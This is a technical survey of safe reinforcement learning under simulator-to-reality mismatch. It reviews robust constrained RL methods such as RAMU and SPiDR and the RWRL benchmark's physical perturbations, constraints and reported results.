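*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) extends constrained policy optimization, an established safe RL algorithm. The extended version works with large or continuous state spaces and has guarantees on worst-case reward improvement and constraint violation at every training iteration. Guarantees at each iteration are useful because training a large neural network stops before it reaches the exact optimum.

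Other work focuses on proving that an algorithm reaches a good policy. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues, 2024) keeps the adjustable fine. *Strong duality* means the right fine turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with the same best value. According to As and colleagues, the method takes the form of a game, with an algorithm that provably approaches a safe policy and error bounds that apply after finitely many steps.

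*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with an *epigraph form*, which turns the objective into another constraint. The method sets a target $b$ for worst-case reward and looks for the policy with the smallest shortfall, defined as the larger of the amount by which worst-case reward falls below $b$ and the amount by which worst-case cost exceeds $d$. It raises $b$ if some policy has no shortfall and lowers it otherwise, halving the remaining range each time to approach the best achievable target. Reward and cost are each evaluated under their own worst-case dynamics, so the conflict in the combined score doesn't arise. According to As and colleagues, the method guarantees both safety and optimality.

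Proofs for gradient methods often need *gradient dominance*, meaning that a policy that small changes can't improve is already close to the best. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) presents counterexamples to a version of this property in robust MDPs and gives conditions that guarantee it. A convergence proof that relies on the property must therefore first show that it holds.

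A valid convergence proof may guarantee only very slow progress. In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025), an adversary adjusts the dynamics while the agent adjusts its policy. When the algorithm learns from samples, its error shrinks like $1/T^{1/3}$ after $T$ iterations, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a thousand times as many iterations.

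*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) gives what it describes as the first bound on the number of samples a robust CMDP needs, $\tilde O(|S||A|H^5/\epsilon^2)$. $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the number of steps in a run and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. Dividing each of the cart's four state variables into 20 bins gives 160,000 states. With 10 possible pushes, 100 steps and an error of 1, the bound is $1.6\times10^{16}$ samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. As and colleagues trained with at most 200 million simulated steps, so the bound is not a practical guide for a problem of this size.

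As a compromise, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) enforces the budget separately in each of a finite number of sampled models. This approximates the worst case while an agent explores a system it doesn't fully know. Like any method that checks each simulator separately, it can't detect an error that every sampled model shares.

### RAMU: giving more weight to the bad models

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) presents RAMU, a compromise between the average and the maximum. RAMU changes how the agent estimates future reward and cost.

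RL algorithms commonly learn these estimates by *temporal-difference learning*. After each step, the algorithm compares its estimate of future cost with a target, which is the cost just paid plus $\gamma$ times the estimated future cost from the next state. It then moves the estimate towards the target. With several candidate models of the dynamics, the plain target for cost averages over them:

$$c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{p\sim\mu}\big[\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}V(s')\big].$$

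The risk-averse target replaces the outer average with a risk measure $\rho$:

$$c(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho_{p\sim\mu}\big(\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}V(s')\big).$$

A well-known choice of $\rho$ is *conditional value at risk*, the average over a fixed share of the worst outcomes. Suppose three equally likely models lead to future costs of 1, 3 and 11, the step itself costs 1, and $\gamma=0.9$. The plain target averages all three models and is $1+0.9\times5=5.5$. Averaging only the worst two gives $1+0.9\times7=7.3$, and using only the worst gives 10.9. For reward, the measure gives more weight to the models with the lowest future reward, so the worst models for reward can differ from the worst models for cost.

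Conditional value at risk is *coherent*, meaning it rises when every outcome gets worse, shifts and scales with the outcomes, and never penalises spreading a risk. Every coherent measure equals the worst average over some set of reweightings of the outcomes. In the example, no model may have a weight above one half, so the worst permitted weights are 0, ½ and ½, which give 7. Queeney and Benosman use this equivalence to show that their framework solves a class of distributionally robust problems, in which the agent guards against a set of probability distributions. They don't need to train an adversary, because they can calculate their measures by sorting and weighting.

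They also need data from only one training environment, because one can create alternative next states by altering the recorded ones. For example, if a recorded step moves the cart 0.10 to the right, one can change the move to 0.09 or 0.11 and treat the results as predictions from other models.

The equivalence protects against reweightings of the candidate models, but not against dynamics that no reweighting can produce. If every model gives the same wrong future cost, any coherent risk measure returns that cost. As and colleagues accordingly describe RAMU as lacking a formal safety guarantee. They also note that one could combine RAMU with domain randomization, although its official implementation doesn't.

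### SPiDR: charging for disagreement

SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization), by As and colleagues, keeps the standard domain-randomization set-up and changes only the costs that the agent receives. It uses disagreement between simulators as a sign that they may be wrong.

1. Draw $N$ parameter settings from the distribution $\mu$, one for each main simulator. For each main simulator, draw $n$ more settings to form its *ensemble*.
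2. In a main simulator, let the policy choose an action $a$ in the current state $s$. Run the simulator one step to get the next state, the reward and the cost.
3. Run every ensemble member one step from the same $s$ and $a$, and compute the variance $v(s,a)$ of their predicted next states.
4. Record $c(s,a)+\lambda v(s,a)$ as the cost, where the designer chooses the multiplier $\lambda$.
5. Continue from the main simulator's next state. The ensemble's predictions serve only to compute $v$.

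Any algorithm for CMDPs can then train on the recorded data, so As and colleagues pair SPiDR with several existing ones. The ensembles need extra simulation, but their members can run in parallel, and the deployed policy doesn't need an ensemble.

For a state with several components, such as position and velocity, $v$ is the sum of their variances:

$$v(s,a)=\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}),$$

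where $s_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the $i$-th prediction.

Suppose the state is just the cart's position and four simulators predict that the cart will move to 1.00, 1.02, 0.98 and 1.04. The mean is 1.01, and the deviations from it are −0.01, 0.01, −0.03 and 0.03. Their squares sum to 0.0020, so $v=0.0020/4=0.0005$. With $\lambda=200$, the penalty is 0.1, which raises the cost of an otherwise zero-cost step to 0.1. A policy that spent its whole run in such states would accumulate a discounted penalty of 1 with $\gamma=0.9$, or 10 with $\gamma=0.99$, leaving less of the budget for actual violations.

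The penalty depends on the state and action, so it makes the policy cautious mainly where the simulators disagree, whereas a stricter limit amounts to a uniform penalty. In the cart-pole task, As and colleagues found that $v$ generally increases with the strength of the push and, for any nonzero push, peaks when the pole is nearly upright. The upright position is unstable, so a small difference in a physical parameter can greatly change the outcome there.

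One drawback of the formula is that variance depends on units. Measuring position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000 but leaves the angular terms unchanged. A single $\lambda$ can't correct for that, so the designer's scaling of the state affects which disagreements count most.

### Theorem 4.2 assumes a large enough penalty

Theorem 4.2, one of two theorems by As and colleagues, gives the safety guarantee. It concerns an ideal penalty that, at every state and action, is at least as large as the effect of the worst mismatch between a simulator and the true system. If a policy's average simulated cost, including this penalty, is at most $d$, its true cost is also at most $d$.

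The proof uses Lemma 4.1, which bounds the underestimation of the true cost by the average mismatch along the policy's path. The ideal penalty is at least as large as that bound, so the penalised cost can't be below the true cost.

This also solves the problem with averages. Suppose a policy has a cost of 2 in one simulator and 8 in another, and the true system behaves exactly like the second. The first simulator underestimates the cost by 6, so the ideal penalty must add at least 6 there. Both penalised costs are then at least 8, so their average no longer underestimates the true cost.

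The theorem covers any policy that meets the penalised budget, even a suboptimal one, which matters because training rarely finds the best policy. If no policy meets that budget, the theorem doesn't apply, and As and colleagues suggest improving the simulator or learning safely on the real system. The theorem also doesn't bound the lost reward, and a policy may avoid high-reward states that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

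The main gap is between the ideal penalty and the one the algorithm uses. The ideal penalty depends on $D_W$, the Wasserstein distance between simulated and true dynamics, which nobody knows before deployment. The algorithm instead uses $\lambda v$, which comes entirely from simulation. Theorem 4.2 applies to the algorithm only if $\lambda v$ is at least as large as the ideal penalty.

### Theorem C.8 and the use of variance

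Theorem C.8 is meant to justify that substitution. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$\max_\xi D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^\star)(s,a)\le C_1v(s,a)+C_2\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}}+\frac{C_4}{n}.$$

It relies on three assumptions:

- **C.2, a mild gap.** The true dynamics and every simulator must be within $\varepsilon$ of the average simulator $p_\mu$. The measure here is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes.
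- **C.3, a bounded state space.** No two states are more than $d_s$ apart.
- **C.4, some spread.** The ensemble's predictions must lie at least $c_3$ from their mean, on average, at every state and action.

The proof bounds the distance between the simulated and true next states by the sum of their distances from the ensemble's mean. Assumption C.2 then allows the proof to replace both distances with the spread of the average simulator, which adds an error that depends on $\varepsilon$. The variance can represent the true system's error because the proof assumes that the true system is close to the simulators.

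Assumption C.4 is needed because $D_W$ is a distance while $v$ is a squared distance. If the deviations in the cart example were ten times smaller, the variance would be a hundred times smaller, so the penalty would shrink too fast. Setting a minimum spread $c_3$ limits this effect and leads to $C_1=2/c_3$. The theorem statement omits $c_3$ from the quantities that the constants depend on, but the proof includes it. The four predictions above are on average 0.02 from their mean. With $c_3=0.02$, the first term of the bound is $100\times0.0005=0.05$.

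The error term can easily be larger than that. In the proof, $C_2=\tfrac43d_s+2c_3$, so in a state space 10 units across, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 adds about 0.13. A larger $\lambda$ can cover this too, since $v$ is at least $c_3^2$ under C.4, so a suitable $\lambda$ exists. But calculating it requires $\varepsilon$, which depends on the true dynamics.

The terms with $n$ are a bigger problem. They grow with the number of possible states, because the proof treats the next state as one of finitely many outcomes. Even in the three-state example, with eight predictions and 95% confidence, these terms add more than 8 to the bound, while $D_W$ can't exceed 2, the distance between the farthest states. The bound becomes informative only when the ensemble is dozens of times larger than the number of states. But As and colleagues tried ensembles of 1 to 128 for robots whose states are continuous.

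Assumption C.2 also fits standard simulators poorly. The KL divergence is infinite if the true system can produce an outcome that has zero probability under the average simulator. If the simulators are deterministic and their predictions vary smoothly with a randomised parameter, each exact prediction has zero probability under the average simulator, so even a simulator that matched reality perfectly would violate the assumption. Random noise in the dynamics can remove this problem, and As and colleagues point out that many real systems are noisy.

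The paper fairly describes its appendix as "additional theoretical intuition". The appendix explains why variance might correlate with mismatch when the true system resembles the simulators, but it doesn't certify a particular $\lambda$ for a particular robot.

### Simulators that agree and are wrong

Suppose all four simulators predict that the cart will move to 1.00, but the real cart moves to 1.10. The variance is zero, so the penalty is zero for every $\lambda$, although each simulator is off by 0.1. In general, $v$ doesn't depend on the true system. The predictions 1.00, 1.02, 0.98 and 1.04 give a variance of 0.0005 whether the real cart ends up at 1.01 or 1.30.

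This doesn't contradict either theorem, because the penalty is too small for Theorem 4.2 and identical predictions violate C.4. But a physical effect missing from every simulator can produce this situation.

The penalty may still help if the missing effect matters in the same states as the parameters that vary. For example, at high speed a car's next position is more sensitive to its throttle setting, and its tyres are more likely to slip. Penalising disagreement between simulators with different throttle settings could then slow the car enough to prevent a slip that none of them models. Whether the missing effect and the varied parameters matter in the same states depends on the machine and has to be tested by experiment.

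Random dynamics cause the opposite problem, because $v$ also includes the randomness within each simulator. In Example A.1, all the simulators share the same probabilities, but each draws state 1 or state 2 at random. With a large ensemble, the variance is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$ for the unsafe action $a_1$ and $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for the safe action $a_2$, so SPiDR adds a slightly larger penalty to the safe action. It still selects $a_2$ if $\lambda$ is exactly 3.6, which raises the cost of $a_2$ from 4.5 to the budget of 5.4. With a smaller $\lambda$, the agent sometimes chooses $a_1$ and exceeds the true limit, while a larger $\lambda$ leaves no feasible policy.

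### Disturbing the agent's actions

Another approach is to interfere with the agent instead of varying the simulator. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) first trains a *guide* in a simulator with costs but no task reward. A bonus for moving around keeps the guide from standing still. The guide then helps a second agent, the *student*, learn the task in a new environment with different dynamics. In each run, the student acts until the first cost occurs, and the guide acts for the rest of the run.

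Zubia and colleagues compare three ways to prepare the guide for unfamiliar dynamics: mixing random noise into its actions, mixing in the actions of an adversary that tries to raise cost, and rewarding the guide for unpredictable actions. With an adversary of strength $\alpha$, the executed action is $(1-\alpha)$ times the guide's action plus $\alpha$ times the adversary's. If the guide chooses a push of 0.5, $\alpha=0.29$, and the adversary can choose any push from -1 to 1, the executed push can range from 0.065 to 0.645, and the guide has to stay safe throughout that range.

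*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies unpredictable actions more closely. A cart near the edge of its track has few safe pushes, so an agent that earns a bonus for varied actions has a reason to stay farther from the edge, even if it loses some reward. The paper finds that this makes constraints more robust to action noise, and that the size of the bonus controls how far away the agent stays.

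Theorem 1 of Zubia and colleagues assumes that the two environments have the same actions, that a mapping translates states of the new environment into states of the simulator without losing information relevant to safety, and that the possible new dynamics form a bounded set. The theorem states that, if the simulator's budget is no larger than the real one, there is a distance $\delta$ such that a guide that is safe under all dynamics within $\delta$ of the simulator's is also safe in every possible version of the new environment.

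The proof sets $\delta$ to the largest distance, after translation, between the simulator's dynamics and any of the possible new dynamics. The result is correct but nearly true by definition, because a region that large contains all the possible new dynamics, so anything safe throughout the region is safe under each of them. Calculating $\delta$ requires knowing the possible new dynamics, which are assumed to be unknown during training.

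Training also sets $\alpha$ rather than setting $\delta$ directly. Zubia and colleagues acknowledge that theory links $\alpha$ to $\delta$ only in specific scenarios, so they measure robustness by experiment. Disturbed actions can reproduce the effect of a weak motor quite well, but not a sideways slide that no motor command could cause.

The theorem covers the guide acting alone, but the student still has to learn in the new environment. According to the paper, a student with deterministic actions is more likely to reach states from which the guide can't recover, and a guide that does nothing may be perfectly safe but teaches the student nothing.

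### Adjusting after deployment

Most of these methods fix the policy before running it on the true system. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* instead lets the policy respond to data from that system. A neural network called the *encoder* uses recent transitions to estimate $z$, the list of numbers that describes the environment, and the policy chooses its action from both the state and $z$.

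A proposition in the paper shows what a policy without this information can lose. Suppose that in the same state, action $a_1$ earns at least $\delta$ more reward than $a_2$ in one environment, and $a_2$ earns at least $\delta$ more than $a_1$ in another. A policy that can't tell the environments apart and chooses $a_1$ with probability $q$ loses at least $(1-q)\delta$ in the first and $q\delta$ in the second. At least one of these losses is $\delta/2$ or more, however much training data the policy has had. The paper notes that the same conflict affects safety, since a manoeuvre that is safe with good brakes may be dangerous with weak ones.

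The method also learns the distribution of future costs, including rare bad outcomes, and not just their average. This allows the policy to act cautiously while $z$ is uncertain and take more risk as the estimate improves, without retraining. The paper's Theorem 4.2, which is unrelated to SPiDR's theorem of the same number, proves that for a fixed $z$ and a fixed policy, repeated updates bring the learned cost and reward distributions toward a single correct answer. The theorem doesn't cover whether any simulator resembles the real system.

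The encoder's confidence doesn't settle that question either. The encoder multiplies together one Gaussian distribution per transition, and the product becomes narrower with every factor, even when their means are far apart. A hundred factors with a standard deviation of 1 produce an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the real car slides in a way that no training environment included, the estimate of $z$ could become very precise without describing the slide.

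## How RWRL perturbs its tasks, and what its own experiments showed

Researchers now use RWRL to test safety under a dynamics shift, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built it to study agents that learn on the machine itself, with no simulator to transfer from. Some of their experiments measured how changed physics affects reward. Others measured how often agents violate constraints, but none of the experiments measured how changed physics affects violations.

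### A suite for learning on the machine itself

The suite grew out of the 2019 paper by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, which listed nine obstacles to using RL on real systems. These include safety constraints, changing physics, delays, scarce data and the need to learn from another controller's logs. The 2020 suite implements every obstacle except explainability.

The experiments use four tasks: swinging up the cart-pole, and walking with a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. The cart-pole agent receives 5 numbers at each step and controls one motor, while the humanoid agent receives 67 numbers and controls 21 motors. The code also has a second task for each body, such as balancing the pole or running.

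The 2019 paper points out that real systems have no separate training and evaluation environments, so an agent has to act reasonably well and safely while it learns. The 2020 experiments follow this principle. Each agent trains for 30,000 episodes, in five runs with different random seeds, and its score is usually the average reward over the last 100 training episodes. Most of the experiments therefore involve no dynamics shift in the sense used here, because the agent trains and is scored under the same conditions.

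Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested D4PG and DMPO, which were among the best algorithms on these tasks at the time. Neither algorithm has a cost budget. D4PG trains a network to predict future reward and adjusts a deterministic policy towards the actions with the highest predictions. DMPO's policy samples actions from a learned distribution, and the algorithm repeatedly shifts probability towards the better ones.

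### Which physical parameters change, and by how much

Users of RWRL can change three or four physical parameters per robot:

- **Cart-pole:** the pole's length and mass, and the damping of the hinge and the slider.
- **Walker:** thigh length, torso length, joint damping and contact friction.
- **Quadruped:** shin length, torso density, joint damping and contact friction.
- **Humanoid:** joint damping, contact friction and head size.

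Changing any of these produces a parametric mismatch.

For the training experiments, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues picked one parameter per robot that they expected to change the best policy, then defined four ranges of increasing difficulty.

| Robot | Parameter | Default | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Pole length | 1.0 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 | 0.3–3.0 |
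| Walker | Thigh length | 0.225 | 0.225–0.25 | 0.225–0.4 | 0.15–0.55 | 0.1–0.7 |
| Quadruped | Shin length | 0.25 | 0.25–0.3 | 0.25–0.8 | 0.25–1.4 | 0.25–2.0 |
| Humanoid | Joint damping | 0.1 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.4–1.0 | 0.1–1.2 |

The cart-pole ranges go from mild at the easiest setting to extreme at the hardest. A pole's swing time grows roughly with the square root of its length, so a pole of length 3.0 takes about three times as long to swing as one of length 0.3. The quadruped's shins can be up to eight times their default length.

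The levels differ in the midpoint of their ranges as well as the width. The midpoint of the cart-pole range moves from 1.0 at level 1 to 1.65 at level 4, so the harder levels have longer poles on average. The quadruped's shins are never shorter than the default.

If the printed default of 0.1 is right, the humanoid's first three levels exclude the default robot, and even the easiest level multiplies its joint damping by six to eight. For the cart-pole, the paper's text gives an example range of 0.5 to 3.0, which matches none of the four levels. Anyone comparing results on "RWRL perturbations" should therefore check the actual ranges.

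### Schedules that imitate wear and repair

A *schedule* determines how the chosen parameter changes between episodes. The physics stays fixed within an episode. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used two of the suite's eight schedules in their experiments.

The uniform schedule draws a new value from anywhere in the range, independently of the last one. The cyclic schedule, which imitates wear and repair, adds a random positive amount to the current value and resets it to the bottom of the range once it reaches the top.

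Suppose the cart-pole uses the level 2 range, 0.7 to 1.7, and starts at its default length of 1.0. The random increases come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, keeping only their size. One possible sequence is:

| Episode | Increase drawn | Pole length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 1.37 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 1.57 |
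| 7 | 0.06 | 1.63 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 1.72, so it resets to 0.70 |

The average increase is about 0.08, so a full cycle from 0.7 to 1.7 takes about 13 episodes. Under the uniform schedule, the length would change by about 0.33 on average between episodes. The length in one episode therefore predicts the length in the next much better under the cyclic schedule, except at a reset.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could adapt to these slow changes. D4PG and DMPO are poorly suited to doing so. Their policies choose each action from the current observation, which doesn't include the pole's length. Both algorithms also learn from a large store of past steps. D4PG keeps two million, or about 2,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, which would cover roughly 150 cycles of wear and repair. Each update can therefore mix data from short and long poles, so the algorithms probably learn one compromise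 policy for all lengths.

This makes training under either schedule much like domain randomization of a single parameter. The uniform schedule is exactly that, although the paper presents it as a form of non-stationarity. The remaining schedules include a constant value, a random walk in both directions, and a drift that stops at the edge of the range, similar to unrepaired wear.

### Constraints and the safety coefficient

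RWRL's constraints are yes-or-no conditions that the simulator checks at every step. Most concern harm to the robot itself.

| Robot | Conditions to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Cart position, cart acceleration, and the pole's angular velocity near balance |
| Walker | Joint angles, joint velocities, an upright torso, and no dangerous fall |
| Quadruped | Joint angles, joint velocities, an upright torso, and limited force on the feet |
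| Humanoid | Joint angles, joint velocities, an upright torso, and limited force on the head, torso and feet |

The cart-pole's velocity condition applies only near the upright position, so the agent can swing the pole hard but has to slow it down before balancing. Users can also write their own conditions.

The `safety_coeff` parameter sets how strict the safety limits are. At 1 the limits have their standard values. Lower values tighten them, and the documentation warns that 0 probably makes a task unsolvable. If the coefficient simply multiplied the limits, a value of 0.5 would reduce a cart's limit from one metre on either side of the track's centre to half a metre.

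At each step, the suite returns which constraints are satisfied, but it doesn't set a budget. To turn a task into a CMDP, a user has to assign a cost to each violation and choose the budget $d$. The 2019 paper recommends counting violations of each constraint separately as well as in total. This is sensible because ten steps with a slightly fast joint give the same total as ten hard blows to the head.

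Dulac-Arnold and colleagues counted violations at coefficients of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Violations became more frequent as the limits tightened, which is unsurprising because the learner ignored the constraints. The test measures how demanding the limits are for an agent that pursues only reward, but not how well an agent can obey them.

Violations cluster within an episode. On the cart-pole, the agent breaks the position and acceleration limits most often while it swings the cart back and forth to raise the pole. A longer pole might need a longer or wider swing and so cause more violations, but testing this would take a separate experiment with both the constraints and the perturbations switched on.

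### A trained policy under changed physics

One RWRL experiment does involve a dynamics shift. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained D4PG to convergence on each task with no added difficulties, then changed the robot's physical parameters and measured the trained policy's reward. This is a zero-shot sim-to-sim test, although they don't call it one.

The effect depended strongly on which parameter changed. Some changes did little, but in many cases the policy failed completely. This fits the idea that a policy relies on some physical properties more than others. For example, a cart-pole policy has to time its pushes to the pole's swing, so a change in the pole's length could cause it to mistime every push.

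The experiment was partly meant to guide the settings of later ones. It helped identify which parameters were likely to affect learning, and the four difficulty levels came after it. It also showed that a policy with near-perfect reward on the nominal model can be useless on a changed one. But low reward doesn't imply high cost, since a cart that stops moving earns almost no reward and stays on its track. A cart that keeps balancing the pole may still drift over the edge.

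### Training while the physics changes

In the second experiment, the agents trained on the perturbed tasks from the start. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues ran D4PG and DMPO on all four robots, at all four difficulty levels, with both the uniform and cyclic schedules. Wider ranges slowed learning on every robot.

The slowdown could come partly from having more to learn and partly from a lower maximum reward, because the best single policy for pole lengths between 0.3 and 3.0 may earn less than the best policy for any one length. Training a separate agent at each of several fixed lengths would separate these effects by showing how much reward was available at each.

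The agents were also trained and evaluated on the same range of physics. A good score at level 2 means that the agent can handle poles of length 0.7 to 1.7 on average, after thousands of episodes with such poles. It gives little evidence of how the agent would do with a pole of length 2.0, or with the worst pole in the range. The perturbation experiments report average reward, although the 2019 paper had argued that a real system's worst case can matter more than its average, and that respecting safety can matter much more than reward.

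### All the difficulties at once

The third experiment is the suite's headline benchmark, the *combined challenge*. It applies several difficulties together at three settings, of which these are the mildest and the most severe:

| Difficulty | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before an action takes effect | 3 steps | 9 steps |
| Delay before an observation arrives | 3 steps | 9 steps |
| Delay before a reward arrives | 10 steps | 40 steps |
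| Steps for which each action is held | 1 (no repetition) | 3 |
| Standard deviation of noise on actions and observations | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Chance that a sensor sticks, and for how long | 1%, 1 step | 10%, 10 steps |
| Chance that a sensor drops out, and for how long | 1%, 1 step | 10%, 10 steps |
| Meaningless extra numbers in the observation | 10 | 50 |
| Range of physical parameters | Level 1 | Level 3 |

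The highest possible score on these tasks is 1,000 per episode. The average scores were:

| Task | Algorithm | No added difficulty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | D4PG | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Cart-pole | DMPO | 859 | 464 | 156 | 138 |
| Walker | D4PG | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Walker | DMPO | 978 | 474 | 65 | 63 |
| Quadruped | D4PG | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Quadruped | DMPO | 998 | 568 | 180 | 145 |
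| Humanoid | D4PG | 934 | 103 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Humanoid | DMPO | 788 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Even in the easy setting, which combines the difficulties, D4PG lost about 44% of its cart-pole score and 89% of its humanoid score. According to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the algorithms came close to their best performance when they faced the easy version of each difficulty alone, so much of the loss must come from combining them.

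Difficulties can add up, as the delays do. In the easy setting, an agent sees the pole start to fall three steps late, and its response takes another three steps to reach the motor. The total delay is six steps, the same as one of the medium delays alone. In the hard setting, the total is eighteen.

D4PG lost the least performance on the quadruped, where it kept 79% of its score in the easy setting. The quadruped's body is more stable than the others, which is also how Dulac-Arnold and colleagues explain its tolerance of repeated actions. The number of motors matters less, since D4PG learns to walk faster with the quadruped than with the walker, which has half as many.

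These scores can't isolate the effect of changed physics, because too much else changes at the same time. The separate tests give some hints about the causes. Both algorithms tolerated long reward delays on most tasks, and extra meaningless inputs did little harm on the cart-pole, walker and quadruped. Delayed actions and observations did much more harm, as did faulty sensors. In the hard setting, the noise on the cart-pole's action has a standard deviation equal to the largest push the agent can choose, so the agent would struggle even if the pole's length were unchanged.

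Scores in the medium and hard settings also leave little room to distinguish algorithms. D4PG's quadruped score is slightly higher in the hard setting than in the medium one, but both scores vary by more than 120 points, so the difference isn't meaningful. On the humanoid, almost every score is near zero. An algorithm that coped somewhat better with changed physics might not score visibly higher there while the delays remained.

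### Changed physics and constraints in separate experiments

The combined challenge leaves out the safety constraints. It also leaves out the mixed reward from Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' other safety experiment, which gave the agent credit for each constraint it satisfied. Putting the experiments side by side makes the gap clear:

| Experiment | Changed physics | Agent has a reason to obey constraints | Main result reported |
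|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits | No | No | Violations |
| Mixed reward | No | Yes | Reward and violations |
| Converged policy, changed parameters | Yes | No | Reward |
| Training under perturbation | Yes | No | Reward |
| Combined challenge | Yes | No | Reward |

The original results don't include the same policy's cost under two sets of dynamics, so one can't use them to calculate how much constraint costs are underestimated. That would require an experiment that trains an agent to meet a cost budget, then changes the physics and counts its violations again.

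This isn't a flaw given the aim of the experiments. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wanted to show that leading algorithms struggled with each difficulty separately, and they left better methods to others. Their results support the claim that policies can lose most of their reward when the physics changes, but they aren't evidence that those policies also break safety limits.

In keeping with RWRL's emphasis, *Gym4ReaL* describes it as a suite for partial observability, delayed rewards and non-stationarity, and mentions constraints only when discussing another suite, Safe-Control-Gym.

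### From changing physics to a training range and a test range

The code already contained the components of a safety test, and later researchers combined them. Mankowitz and colleagues did so in 2020. Queeney and Benosman used the suite to test RAMU, and As and colleagues follow a similar set-up. They give each task separate ranges for training and evaluation, abandoning the principle that the two are the same.

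Each task has some parameters that change only in testing, such as the cart-pole's pole length, and others that also vary during training, such as motor strength (*gear* in the simulator).

| Task | Varies in training and testing | Varies only in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Motor strength, +0 to +5 | Pole length, −0.25 to +0.25 |
| Walker, walking | Motor strength, +0 to +20 | Torso length, −0.75 to +0.75 |
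| Quadruped, running | Lift and extension motor strength, ×0.75 to ×1.5 | Torso density, −300 to +300; friction, −0.95 to 0; turning motor strength, ×0.5 to ×2 |
| Humanoid, walking | Hip motor strength, ±20 on two axes and ±60 on the third | Friction, −0.05 to +0.05; knee motor strength, −40 to +40 |

The table shows how much the test differs from the original suite. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues don't list motor strength among their parameters. The quadruped runs instead of walking, and its test changes three hidden properties, while the cart-pole's test changes one. If the default pole length is still 1.0, the test range is 0.75 to 1.25, which is wider than the original level 1 but excludes the long poles of level 2.

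As et al. also use one type of constraint per task. They limit the cart's position, the walker's joint velocities, and the joint angles of the quadruped and the humanoid. A humanoid that meets its budget in this test has kept its joints within range, but it might still fall on its head because the cost doesn't include the force limits.

The split makes it possible to measure constraint underestimation directly. It also changes the suite from a test of how well an agent learns on a system whose physics varies to a test of how safely a trained policy transfers to physics it wasn't trained on. Results from the original and newer versions therefore aren't comparable, even when both papers report a score for "RWRL cart-pole".

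### An inactive repository and its ports

The original code appears to be unmaintained. Its repository, Google Research's *Real-World Reinforcement Learning (RWRL) Challenge Framework* (2020), dates from March 2020. A March 2025 copy of the repository's records lists the last change as 11 August 2020, one day before Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold (2020) announced the suite in *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges*. The repository tracker SourcePulse, on its page *realworldrl_suite*, also lists the project as inactive and its last commit as five years old.

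The code is awkward to run because it is old. One of the example agents needs TensorFlow 1.15, an old version of Google's machine-learning library, and the examples look for a licence key for the MuJoCo physics engine. The fifth robot, a manipulator arm, is marked as less tested than the others.

In 2025, As and colleagues rebuilt the RWRL tasks on MuJoCo Playground, a newer collection of robot simulations that runs thousands of copies in parallel on a graphics card, and added RWRL's constraints and perturbations. This makes large experiments much faster. But because the code is new, a difference between its results and older ones may come from the software as well as from the learning method.

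*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also uses RWRL tasks and constraints with perturbed physical parameters, and returns to the suite's original focus on learning on the target system. Its method, SOOPER, starts with a safe backup policy. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the backup took over. If the total is below the budget, the learning policy may act. Otherwise, the backup controls the rest of the episode.

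For example, with a budget of 10, an agent that has incurred a cost of 6 may continue if the pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost is 3, but not if it is 5. The proof shows that, with a chosen probability, the agent stays within budget in every training episode, provided that the backup is safe and the learned model's error estimates are reliable. Here the agent gathers data under the perturbed dynamics, so the results measure safety during learning, not zero-shot transfer.

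## Constraint tests with changed physical parameters in RWRL and Safety Gym

RWRL's original experiments did not establish whether a policy that stays within its cost budget under one set of physical parameters also does so under another. Later researchers tested this on RWRL tasks and on a modified Safety Gym task. These tests change parameter values but keep the equations of motion, so the results apply only to parametric mismatch.

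### The first measurements on RWRL tasks

Mankowitz and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how model errors affect an agent's ability to meet constraints, so they first tested whether they do. They trained a constrained version of D4PG on ten tasks until it met its constraint limit on the nominal model, then ran the same policy while changing a physical parameter by increasing amounts. Reward fell and constraint violations rose as the change grew on the cart-pole, walker and quadruped.

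The main experiment compared training methods on six tasks. Each task has three parameter values for training, the first of which is the default, and nine or ten unseen values for testing.
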